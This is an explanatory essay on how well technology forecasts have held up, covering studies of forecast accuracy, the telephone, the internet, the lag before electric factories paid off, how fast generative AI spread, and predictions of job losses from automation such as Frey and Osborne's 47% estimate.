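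The Army study used a lower standard in one important respect. A forecast earned full marks if, at any time up to 2020, anyone in a technologically advanced country had tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. No army had to have bought it in quantity. The grading was strict in another respect, because Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats and treated "possible, if research succeeds" as an unconditional prediction.

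The largest collection of forecasts comes from Japan, whose government has run a Delphi survey on science and technology about every five years since 1971. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that expert panels judged about 70% of the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys to have come about at least in part. The panels did not compare the expected dates with the actual ones. When NISTEP, the Japanese institute responsible for the surveys, first assessed the 1971 topics, it reported that 64% had come about in full or in part. But it left out topics expected after 1991 unless they had already come true, which raises the figure.

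Some of the Japanese topics show why dates matter. A way to stop cancers from spreading appeared in repeated surveys, and each time the experts predicted a later date. In the 1997 survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. Just after they answered, a team in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way. Yokoo attributes this miss to the survey's use of medians, which can hide a far-sighted minority.

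| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 years or more ahead | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on several subjects, 10 years or more ahead | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Average grade of 2 or better from eight judges | about 45% |
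| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Had come true or was on the way | under 50% |
| Yokoo | 4,320 Japanese survey topics | Had come about at least in part, at any date | about 70% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare in 2020 | Tested, on sale or in trial use by 2020, with part marks | 76% |

Studies that allow more leeway on timing and completeness tend to report higher success rates. The studies also differ in their subjects and forecasters, so scoring standards can't explain the whole range of results. Still, long-range forecasts are a good deal more reliable about whether a device will eventually exist than about the decade in which it will appear.

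### Whether expertise helped

Wise found that forecasters' accuracy was at best weakly related to their general technical expertise and unrelated to their expertise in the particular subject. Tetlock later reached a similar conclusion about forecasts in politics and economics. His conclusion carries more weight because he collected the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Over almost 20 years, he gathered 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically rated the likelihood of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most questions looked one, three or five years ahead.

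Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, and about 27% of the events they called certain did not happen. Specialty, years of experience and access to secret information made no difference to their accuracy, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). Reviewers often summarize this with Tetlock's joke that the experts did little better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock and his co-authors complain in a later paper, *Long range subjective probability*, that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

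The figures support that complaint. Events the experts called certain happened about 73% of the time, and events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time. If the labels had been assigned at random, the two rates would have been about the same. The experts therefore did better than chance, but they were much too confident. That overconfidence is still a serious problem for planning, because a government that ignores everything its advisers call impossible will be surprised by about one such event in seven.

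Many of the experts defended their failed predictions. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins lists the usual replies: that the prediction had nearly come true, that it had been the safer mistake to make, or that the questions covered too short a period. Few experts applied the "nearly" defence to rivals who had wrongly predicted the opposite. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for some of these excuses, but the experts he called hedgehogs, who explained everything by one big idea, still did worse than the rest.

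Knowledge may still help people forecast. Tetlock compared experts mostly with other well-informed people, and his questions were about politics and economics, where Albright's kind of steady trend is rare. Luu attributes the programmer Steve Yegge's relatively good record to deep knowledge of his field and to what he learned inside Amazon and Google. But Yegge is one person, so more weight should go to Wise's and Tetlock's results, which suggest that credentials are a poor guide to whose forecast to believe.

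### Inventions and their effects

Most of these studies contain few forecasts of effects, so they cannot confirm or refute Wise's result about them. Albright's 100 items are technical innovations. Kott and Perconti ignored how widely armies used a weapon, reasoning that this depends on whether a war breaks out. Mullins excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen" as impossible to verify, so a forecast that cars would empty city centres would not have counted even if the centres had emptied.

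Mullins's figures for different subjects are weak evidence that social effects are harder to predict than technology. Forecasts about the economy came true only half as often as those about technology, but more than half of the economic forecasts came from imagined scenarios, one of the weaker methods. Population, which is also a social subject, had the highest rate of all, though population forecasters already know much of the answer because many of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born.

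In the first two Japanese surveys, which included many topics with a social side, social obstacles or a lack of demand were relatively often the reason a topic failed. In later surveys, which dealt more with basic science, technical problems made up a growing share of the reasons.

RAND's automation panel did forecast a social effect. Almost all its members thought machines would cause a very serious unemployment problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The majority thought governments would prevent the worst. The panel also rated ten remedies. Those it considered most desirable, such as new kinds of jobs and retraining, were mostly the ones it considered most effective and most likely to happen. This may be because governments tend to adopt good policies, but it is at least as likely that the panel's hopes influenced its forecasts.

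One small study, described by Kott and Perconti, had better results on a social subject. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 scenarios about mental health care and expected nine to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in twenty. Muehlhauser was more pessimistic in the post on futurists. His impression was that futurists had shown little ability to predict the long-term social consequences of technologies or which workable inventions would sell, though he said he would like to see a systematic survey.

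Hit rates also leave out developments that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and it is common in the field. A forecaster who named ten inventions in 1960 and got all ten right would score 100%, even if the list omitted the personal computer. That forecaster also could not have predicted how personal computers would change offices and homes.

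## Predicting what people will use a technology for, and how soon

A forecaster who correctly predicts an invention must also predict what people will use it for and how quickly it will spread. Engineers can build a working telephone without knowing whether its owners will use it to summon doctors, listen to concerts or gossip. The telephone is a good test of whether anyone can foresee a technology's uses and the pace of its adoption, because many people wrote about its future and a group of researchers later checked their predictions.

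### Forecasts of the telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led that group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They collected forecasts about the telephone from its invention in 1876 to the Second World War, and asked which were good, which went wrong and why. Pool published the results most fully in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983).

Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, made one of the best forecasts of how people would use it. In March 1878 he wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company. At the time, people mostly used telephones in pairs, with a private wire between two buildings. Bell proposed running a wire from each home, shop and factory to a central office, where staff could connect any two of them. He expected that wires would later join the central offices of different cities, so that people in distant parts of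 the country could talk.

A central office makes the network much cheaper. Connecting 1,000 subscribers directly to one another takes 499,500 wires (1,000 × 999 / 2), but connecting each of them to a central office takes only 1,000. Bell had an example to draw on, since a commercial exchange had opened in Connecticut two months earlier. He gave no dates, and the first line across the United States did not open until 1915. But he correctly described both the network and its main use.

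Carey and Elton (2010) give Bell less credit. In *When Media Are New*, a study of how people take up new communication technologies, they suppose that Bell would have told a forecaster to expect people to use the telephone for concerts, church sermons and important conversations between leading businessmen. The 1878 letter counts against this, but some of Bell's early demonstrations support it. In 1876 he impressed the judges at an exhibition in Philadelphia by transmitting Hamlet's soliloquy, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, and he later had an organist in Boston play "Yankee Doodle" to an audience in New York.

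Using the telephone for broadcasting was a reasonable idea before radio. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that carried news, share prices, concerts and lectures. It eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. Radio later provided the same service without wires.

Theodore Vail made the other outstanding forecast. He left a senior post in the railway mail service to become the first general manager of Bell's company in 1878, and a Post Office official told him he was throwing away a career for "a damned old Yankee notion". History of Computer Communications' *Vail Joins the Bell Telephone Company* credits him with seeing the telephone's potential as soon as he was shown a pair of telephones, but people tell such stories about those who turn out to be right. The charter of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which Vail headed from its founding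 in 1885, is better evidence of his foresight. It set out a plan to link every town in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and to reach the rest of the world by cable and other means.

William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, is often mocked for saying in 1878 that Britain needed the telephone less than America did. His reason, according to Elon University's online collection of old predictions, was that Britain had a "superabundance of messengers, errand boys and things of that kind". He was right about relative uptake for decades. By 1914 Americans had about five times as many telephones per head as the British. But cheap messengers may not have been the main cause, because the Post Office also restricted the private companies that competed with its telegraphs.

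The most famous failure came in 1876, when William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. Western Union then had 185,000 miles of telegraph wire and handled nearly 20 million messages a year, while the telephone worked poorly over long distances. In a retrospective, IEEE Spectrum (1976) concluded that the decision "wasn't so ridiculous after all". Western Union soon changed its mind and was competing with Bell by the end of 1877.

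Some of the other evidence that people failed to foresee the telephone's use is doubtful. Elon University reproduces a scathing report by a Western Union committee but warns that it may be apocryphal. It also quotes President Rutherford Hayes as asking Bell in 1876 who would ever want to use a telephone, although Hayes did not become president until 1877.

### Why the telephone's builders did better than commentators

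Pool's group found that the best forecasts came from people who combined technical knowledge with a business plan. Bell and Vail had to work out what a line would cost, who would pay for it and what customers would use it for, and they would lose money if they were wrong. Journalists and reformers did not take that risk, and some of them expected the telephone to defeat crime because anyone could call the police at once. Neither the people who built the telephone system nor experts in law enforcement predicted this. The telephone proved useful to police, but also to bookmakers and bootleggers.

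Pool's explanation is plausible, but Bell and Vail were mostly predicting uses, while the journalists who wrote about crime were predicting a wider effect, which is harder. When telephone engineers predicted wider effects, they could be just as wrong. John J. Carty, who became AT&T's chief engineer, correctly suggested in 1891 that people might one day telephone without wires. But he also expected a worldwide telephone system to give everyone a common language or understanding of languages and to unite them in peace.

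Luck and power may also explain part of the builders' success. Elisha Gray, who nearly beat Bell to the patent, understood the technology as well as anyone and had a financial interest in it, yet he wrote in 1875 that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". If Bell's company had failed, historians would probably quote Bell's letter as an example of an inventor's vanity. *Telephomania* (2014) warns that one tradition of telephone history is written from the viewpoint of the men who came to run AT&T.

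Those men could also make their forecasts come true. Pool thought early expectations of cheap service for everyone had been self-fulfilling. Other historians attribute more to competition from independent companies, which began after Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Either way, the expectation was slow to come true. About 42% of American households had a telephone in 1929, and the share then fell during the Depression.

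A later AT&T forecast is the clearest evidence that technical knowledge and a business plan are not enough to predict demand. In the 1960s the company expected a million of its Picturephone video telephones to be in use by 1980 and two million by 1985. Carey and Elton report that almost nobody bought one. AT&T had excellent engineers and far better sales data than Bell had in 1878. The journalist Kate Field, who had neither, correctly predicted in 1878 that people talking over hundreds of miles would eventually see each other. But video calls took well over a century to become common, and her forecast gave no date, so it would have been little help to AT&T.

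Pool's group also looked for forecasts by historians and social scientists, and was disturbed to find very few significant ones. The study therefore shows little about whether these scholars would have predicted better than engineers or journalists.

Telephone companies failed to foresee how much people would use the telephone to socialize. They had modelled it on the telegraph, whose customers kept messages short. In 1909 a local manager who disapproved of social calls found that 30% of calls were "idle gossip" and lasted seven and a half minutes on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills*. Fischer's *America Calling*, a history based on three Californian communities, describes how the industry vigorously discouraged women's social calls and later promoted them wholeheartedly. Pricing partly explains the early hostility.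 Many customers paid a flat rate for local calls, so a long chat tied up a line without bringing in more money.

### Early predictions about the internet

Elon University and the Pew Research Center later collected thousands of predictions made about the internet between 1990 and 1995. Pew Research Center's *Why Predictions Matter* notes that many people who forecast a technology's consequences hope to profit, while others hope to help society make better choices. So the entries mix forecasts with advertisements and advice. One entry from 1995 quotes Rob Glaser, the founder of an internet company, arguing that everyone should have access to the network. This is mainly a proposal, and scoring it as a prediction would change its meaning.

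The newspaper columnist Robert Samuelson made a more careful attempt in 1993. He argued that new technologies usually spread slowly because they create technical, economic and legal problems. As Elon University records, he contrasted television, which went from almost no American homes in 1945 to 86% of them in 1960, with the telephone, which had reached only 40% by 1940. He thought the telephone was more typical. The internet spread more like television, going from about 14% of American adults in 1995 to about half in 2000. But Samuelson was writing partly about alliances between cable and telephone companies, and he was right to be sceptical of those, as their plans for interactive television mostly failed.

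Two other well-known predictions from 1995 were wrong. In February, the astronomer Clifford Stoll used a Newsweek article to ridicule the prediction by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT that people would buy books and newspapers over the internet. Amazon began selling books online that July. In December, Robert Metcalfe predicted that the internet would suffer a catastrophic collapse in 1996, which did not happen. Metcalfe had co-invented Ethernet, a standard way of connecting computers, and founded a company to sell it, so he is another example of a forecaster who was badly wrong despite having both technical knowledge and business experience.

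The most quoted mistake is the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". The science writer Matt Ridley cites it in an essay on innovation as evidence that nobody can foresee such things. He also lists a 1990 report on the future of telecoms that left out mobile phones.

Krugman's article predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other. This was plainly wrong, and resembles the mistake of the manager who disapproved of gossip in 1909. The article's other prediction, that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had, is a little harder to score for 2005, when online shopping was still only 2 or 3% of American retail sales. But by then firms used the internet for far more than they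 had ever used fax machines for, and few economists would defend the comparison today. Krugman later admitted that he had been wrong.

### Why uses are hard to foresee

According to *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg called the future "obviously not obvious" to people who saw the major inventions of the twentieth century arrive. One reason is that people find uses the designers had not planned. In the late 1970s the British Post Office launched videotex, which sent pages of text over telephone lines to television sets. It expected customers to pay for information and treated messages between users as a minor extra. Carey and Elton report that messaging was moderately successful while the information service failed, except in France, where the government subsidised it.

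Uses also depend on prices. Businesses paid 100 dollars an hour for early online databases, so some providers assumed that households would consider 20 dollars a bargain, but households had no comparable need for the information. People also try things with a cheap service that they would never try with an expensive one. When mobile calls were expensive, it was natural to think of the phone as a tool for emergencies.

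That assumption seems to have caused one of the costliest forecasting errors. In the early 1980s, the consulting firm McKinsey reportedly told AT&T that the world would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. The United States alone had 106 million that year. AT&T left the business, then spent about $16 billion in the 1990s to get back in.

Other inventions can create or eliminate a use for a technology. In 2003 about 9% of American households had a television that could show high-definition broadcasts, but most of them used it to watch films on DVD. In 1998 Wall Street analysts expected 30 million people to use satellite phones by 2006, but only about half a million did, because ordinary mobile networks had already reached most of the intended customers. Forecasting demand for satellite phones would have required a good forecast for mobile phones too.

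Carey and Elton also set out the problem as a formula. In slightly simplified form, expected demand for a new product in period m is

$$D(m) = \sum_{n=1}^{m} p(n)\, d(m \mid n)$$

where p(n) is the probability that the product takes off in period n, and d(m | n) is the demand in period m if it does. Suppose a product has an 80% chance of taking off in time and would then sell 100 units. Expected demand is 0.8 × 100 = 80 units. A forecaster who says 100 has ignored the chance of failure, while one who says 80 is certain to be wrong about this particular product, since it will sell either 100 or none.

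Most forecasters seem to ignore the chance of failure. Carey and Elton know of no published forecast that a new communication product would fail, although by one estimate more than 90% of all new consumer products do. Sponsors of forecasts are often trying to raise money for the product, so they don't welcome pessimistic forecasts, and Carey and Elton know of several cases where the sponsor suppressed one.

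Forecasters can repeat this mistake for years. Bradner (1997) noted that for five years most analysts had predicted that annual sales of ATM, a networking technology, would approach $10 billion within five years, changing only the target year. He blamed another failed forecast, for a type of digital telephone line called ISDN, on the telephone companies' incompetent pricing.

### Why electric factories took forty years

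A technology can also find its main use long before it has much economic effect. By the late 1980s American firms had spent heavily on computers for years, but productivity was growing slowly. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990) argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity.

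Light bulbs were available by 1879, and power stations were operating in New York and London a few years later. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's account of David's argument. In 1899 electric motors accounted for less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The share took about two more decades to reach half.

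Much of the delay came from the way factories were built. A steam factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts running through the building. Belts connected each machine to a shaft. Since long shafts wasted power, owners put the machines on several floors close to the engine and arranged them by how much power they needed. If the engine or a main shaft stopped, everything attached to it stopped too.

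At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as before. The larger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then put up cheaper single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

Few owners had good reason to do this quickly, because their old factories still worked and the savings on power rarely justified tearing down a sound building. Electricity was also expensive until large power companies brought the price down, mostly after 1910. Architects and engineers had to learn to design the new factories, and workers and managers had to learn to run them. Such learning can lower measured productivity at first, as Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* points out,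 because firms spend time and money on it before it increases their output.

In the 1920s, productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David linked roughly half of this acceleration to the spread of motors that drove individual machines. His estimate is a statistical association, and factories were also adopting assembly lines and other new methods in those years, so the true share could be smaller or larger.

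David's argument implied that computers might raise productivity later, and for a while they seemed to. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3% a year over the following decade. Economists attribute much of that acceleration to computers and communication equipment. After about 2004, growth slowed again, even as smartphones spread. Someone using electricity as a guide in 1990 would have correctly expected an improvement, but would not have expected it to end so soon.

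Sceptics replied that electricity and computers had little in common. David defended the comparison in a later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. Economists had explained the weak productivity figures in three ways: statisticians were failing to measure the gains, people had expected too much of computers, and firms needed time to learn and reorganise. David argued that a change of this kind would probably involve all three.

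That makes his account hard to test. If productivity rises, the lag has ended, and if it doesn't, firms may need more time or the statistics may be missing the gains. David also stressed in *Computer and Dynamo* that such transitions depend on chance and earlier choices. Forecasters therefore can't treat his forty-year lag for electricity as a standard delay for other technologies, though some economists have used his account to predict the effects of AI.

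### Whether people overestimate the short run and underestimate the long run

Ridley and many others think forecasters usually expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. People often call this Amara's law, after the Silicon Valley researcher Roy Amara, although Ridley doubts Amara was the first to say it.

Ridley's explanation is that uptake starts slowly and then suddenly takes off, which a simple S-shaped curve can show:

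$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here f is the share of people who use the technology after t years, t₀ is the year when it reaches half of them, and k sets how steep the curve is. If t₀ is 20 and k is 0.26, about 7% of people use the technology after 10 years and 93% after 30. A forecaster who drew a straight line from zero through the halfway point would predict 25% and 75%, which is too high early on and too low later. A forecaster who also expected the halfway point much too early could be too high at both dates. Putting it at 10 years instead of 20, for example, gives predictions of 50% after 10 years and 100% after 30.

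Forecasts of communication products fit the first half of the saying fairly well. Carey and Elton found six forecasts from the early and mid-1980s of how many American households would have videotex in 1990. The median was about 9 million, and the true figure was about 1 million. They conclude that most forecasts of new media were too high, with some large exceptions. S. C. Gilfillan, who later became a sociologist of invention, expected in 1912 that homes would have their own theatres, with moving pictures and sound, by 1930. He was right about the use but about 25 years too early.

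The second half has less support. The mobile phone forecast for 2000 was far too low, but AT&T's Picturephone forecasts, made almost as far ahead, were far too high. Krugman underestimated the internet in a forecast only seven years ahead. A 1920s text in NCpedia's *Primary Source* noted that telephone use had never fallen in any year and predicted that the industry would grow "as long as the United States grows". Within a few years the Depression had cut the number of American telephones by more than three million, but in the long run the forecast was about right.

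People also tend to test the saying on technologies that became important. It is easy to find early writers who underestimated the car or the internet. The optimists about videotex were wrong in both the short and the long run, but few people now remember their forecasts. A fair test would need many short- and long-range forecasts of the same technologies, and the technologies would have to be chosen before anyone knew which would succeed. The studies of dated forecasts come closer to this, and they found that predicted dates were too early about as often as too late. The saying is a reasonable warning about sales forecasts for products about to launch, but it is weak evidence that any particular technology will eventually exceed expectations.

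### How fast people have taken up generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, has spread faster than most earlier technologies. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about it since 2024. In August 2025, nearly three years after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, about 55% of those surveyed used generative AI. The economists compared this with the use of personal computers and the internet at a similar stage. The table adds Samuelson's figures for the telephone and television.

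| Technology | Counted from | Years later | Share of Americans reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 64 | 40% of households |
| Television | 1945 | 15 | 86% of households |
| Personal computer | 1981 | 3 | about 20% of adults |
| Internet | 1995 | 3 | about 30% of adults |
| Generative AI | 2022 | 3 | about 55% of adults |

How quickly a technology seems to spread depends heavily on the starting date. Samuelson counted the telephone from its invention but television from 1945, almost twenty years after the first demonstrations. The internet would look very slow if it were counted from 1969, when universities first connected their computers. Generative AI also had an advantage over the telephone, because most people already owned a phone or computer that could run ChatGPT and the basic version was free, whereas telephone customers needed a new wire and had to pay for the service.

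These figures measure how many people use a technology at all. The share of work done with generative AI was much lower. In the same surveys, workers used it during about 5.7% of all working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. They estimated that it saved them time equal to about 1.6% of all hours worked. In Gallup's polling at the end of 2025, about half of American employees used AI in their jobs at least occasionally, but only about one in eight used it every day.

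Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the survey question. In autumn 2025, about 10% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and by early 2026 the share was about 18%. Part of that increase came from the new wording.

Generative AI was much more widely used after three years than the personal computer or the internet had been. Its depth of use was closer to that of electricity in 1899, when motors accounted for under 5% of factory power, although this compares a share of working hours with a share of horsepower. Depth of use was growing much faster than it had with electricity. An office worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electric motors often needed a new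 building. Firms may still have to reorganise their work before they get most of the benefit from AI, and the number of people who have tried a chatbot is a poor predictor of how long that will take.

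## Predicting lost jobs

Job loss is the direct effect that people have most often forecast when firms adopt new machines. In an early example from 1589, William Lee invented a frame for knitting stockings and asked Queen Elizabeth I for a patent. According to *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), she refused because she thought the machine would take away her subjects' work and make them beggars. Knitters adopted the frame anyway, and by the 1810s tens of thousands of people in the English Midlands worked with it. The Queen was wrong about the number of jobs, but many of these knitters were very poor, and some joined the Luddites, who smashed knitting frames in protest at low pay.

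### Keynes, Wiener and the debate of the 1960s

The economist John Maynard Keynes published the best-known optimistic forecast in 1930, in an essay called "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren". He thought people were finding ways to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it. He called the result technological unemployment and expected it to pass. Within a hundred years, he predicted, living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high, and people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week. He wanted them to share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts.

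Keynes's hundred-year forecast runs to 2030. Income per head in Britain and the United States is already roughly four to six times its 1930 level, about as he predicted. But the average American employee, including part-timers, still works about 34 hours a week, far more than he expected. People used most of the gains to buy more, though they took some as longer schooling, holidays and retirement.

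Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, predicted in his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* that automatic machines would cause unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He compared the machines to slave labour, with which no paid worker could compete, and thought they would take ten to twenty years to come into wide use. American unemployment had reached about 25% in 1933, but in the twenty years after Wiener's book the annual rate never rose above 7%. His prediction about the machines themselves was much more accurate, as factories began installing computer controls in the late 1950s.

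Many Americans shared his worry in the early 1960s. In 1964 a group including the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It warned that computer-controlled machines would break the link between jobs and incomes, and called for a guaranteed income for everyone. That same year, RAND's automation panel forecast serious unemployment. Congress held hearings, and a presidential commission studied the question for more than a year. In 1966 the commission concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work, and blamed unemployment mainly on slow growth in demand.

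According to a 2022 article by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment then fell to 3.5% as the economy grew faster, and people lost interest in the subject. The commission was right about the decade, but the government had also raised demand by cutting taxes and spending heavily on the Vietnam War. The 1960s therefore give little indication of how automation affects employment without such a stimulus.

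### Jobs that did disappear

Forecasts of lost jobs have been more accurate when they concerned one occupation. Farming is the largest case. Machines picked less than a tenth of the American cotton crop in 1950 and nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s, and many of the families who had picked it by hand moved to the cities. Some workers left first, and farmers bought machines to replace them. Frey and Osborne cite research on the American South that found more mechanisation in areas that low-paid workers had already left.

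Telephone operators are a purer case of replacement. An American patented an automatic exchange in 1891, but the Bell companies did not install such equipment widely until the 1920s. Operating a switchboard was then one of the most common jobs for young women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that automation eliminated most of these jobs in American cities between 1920 and 1940, but did not lower employment among the next generation of young women, who became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. Women who were already operators were more likely to be out of work or in a lower-paid occupation ten years later. Forecasts of harm to operators and of no general unemployment among young women would both have been right.

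Telephone operator jobs then took decades more to shrink to almost nothing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 50,820 operators in 1999 and 5,160 in 2018, a fall of 90%. Over the same period, the number of word processors and typists fell by 80%, and data entry keyers by 66%. About eighty occupations shrank by more than 45%, and together they lost 4.4 million jobs. That was under 4% of all jobs in 1999, and total employment grew by 19 million. Most of these occupations were small, and trade and offshoring contributed to some of the losses. The technologies responsible were mostly old. Typing jobs, for example, were still disappearing more than thirty years after the personal computer went on sale.

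### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Their estimate is the most quoted number in the recent debate.

They began with 702 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and skills each job involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and read the descriptions. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought existing computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They gave 37 of the 70 a 1, as Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, point out in their critique *Behind the headline number* (2019). Cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants got a 1, while surgeons, hairdressers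 and waiters got a 0.

Frey and Osborne then picked nine O\*NET ratings to represent the abilities that engineers found hardest to reproduce. Three concerned physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped spaces), two concerned creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four concerned dealing with people (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).

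A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples, worked out how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels. It gives each occupation a score f and turns the score into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. In the simplest version, f is a weighted sum of the ratings. Frey and Osborne used a more flexible method, called a Gaussian process, in which one rating can matter more or less depending on the others.

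The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, over a hundred random splits. It gave an occupation labelled 1 a higher probability than one labelled 0 about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for the weighted sum. This was a good result, but it showed only that the labels followed a consistent pattern. If the researchers were wrong about accountants, the classifier would have learned their mistake and applied it to similar jobs.

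Finally, they calculated a probability for each of the 702 occupations and added up the workers at each level of risk. Occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 counted as high risk and employed 47% of workers. Another 19% worked in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk ones.

### What the number meant

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that might appear. They classed jobs as high-risk if machines could potentially do them after an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". The 47% is therefore a forecast of what machines could do by a loosely defined date, not an estimate of how many jobs would be lost.

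Many readers still took it as a forecast of job losses. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics article at one point calls it a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall by 47% over 20 years. Others applied the American probabilities to the workforces of Finland, Singapore, South Africa and dozens of other countries. The paper had received more than 4,100 citations by August 2019, according to Coelli and Borland.

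Readers who expected mass redundancies had missed the disclaimers, but Frey and Osborne were partly responsible for the misreading. They suggested treating the probabilities as a rough timeline, and wrote that machines were likely to replace workers in the highest-scoring occupations "relatively soon". They also said that truck driving and legal writing would soon be automated.

Even as a capability forecast, the paper has a mixed record. Language models now draft legal documents, but nearly all trucks still have drivers. The larger mistake was about creative and social work, which Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to take over for decades. *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), describes AI's progress in both since then. In one 2024 experiment, people rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as jokes by humans.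 In another study, language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people.

Frey and Osborne revisited their forecast in 2023 but declined to give a new headline figure, according to *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’* (Meyer, 2023). Frey said that generative AI still required a human in the loop, though he did not expect this to last indefinitely. By early 2026, developers at some firms, including Spotify, mostly reviewed code that AI had written, according to Broady and colleagues.

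### Checks against employment figures

Coelli and Borland objected first to the labels. The O\*NET description of accountants and auditors lists 17 tasks, including interviewing staff, advising managers and designing accounting systems. They could not see how a group that had read the list could call the whole job automatable. Another problem was that the group had been told to assume enough data was available, when collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland also suspected that technology experts tend to overrate their own field's effects.

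They also found that occupations requiring more dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation, even though Frey and Osborne had treated dexterity as an obstacle to it. The share of jobs counted as high-risk depended heavily on the cut-off. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, it was 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with a cut-off of 0.9. Hotel maids and other cleaners, who numbered nearly 900,000, scored 0.69, just below Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 0.7.

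Their second test compared the probabilities with what happened to American jobs from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and about 10.9% in the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The probabilities themselves predicted growth better than the high-risk label did, since occupations with higher probabilities clearly tended to grow more slowly. But most of this pattern disappeared once Coelli and Borland accounted for an older, simpler classification of jobs as routine or non-routine and mental or manual. Routine mental work, such as clerical jobs, grew by about 1%, while the other three kinds grew by 11 or 12%.

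Frey and Osborne's probabilities thus pointed in the right direction but added little to what economists already knew. Some were far off. Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides as high risk, for example, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in those five years. Although Frey and Osborne did not forecast employment, Coelli and Borland's test is fair because it only compares how riskier and safer jobs did. But five years is a short period for testing a forecast about "a decade or two".

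The Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples of jobs under threat, such as truck drivers, cashiers and translators. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than the 6.6% for all jobs. At the start of the period, the bureau had projected growth of 7.8% for the group.

That accuracy depended on errors that cancelled out. The bureau had expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 3%, but it fell by 41%. It had also expected slightly fewer warehouse labourers and others who move goods by hand, but their number grew by 27%, probably because of online shopping. These figures end before generative AI arrived, so they are evidence against the claim that mass job losses had begun by 2018, but not against later claims.

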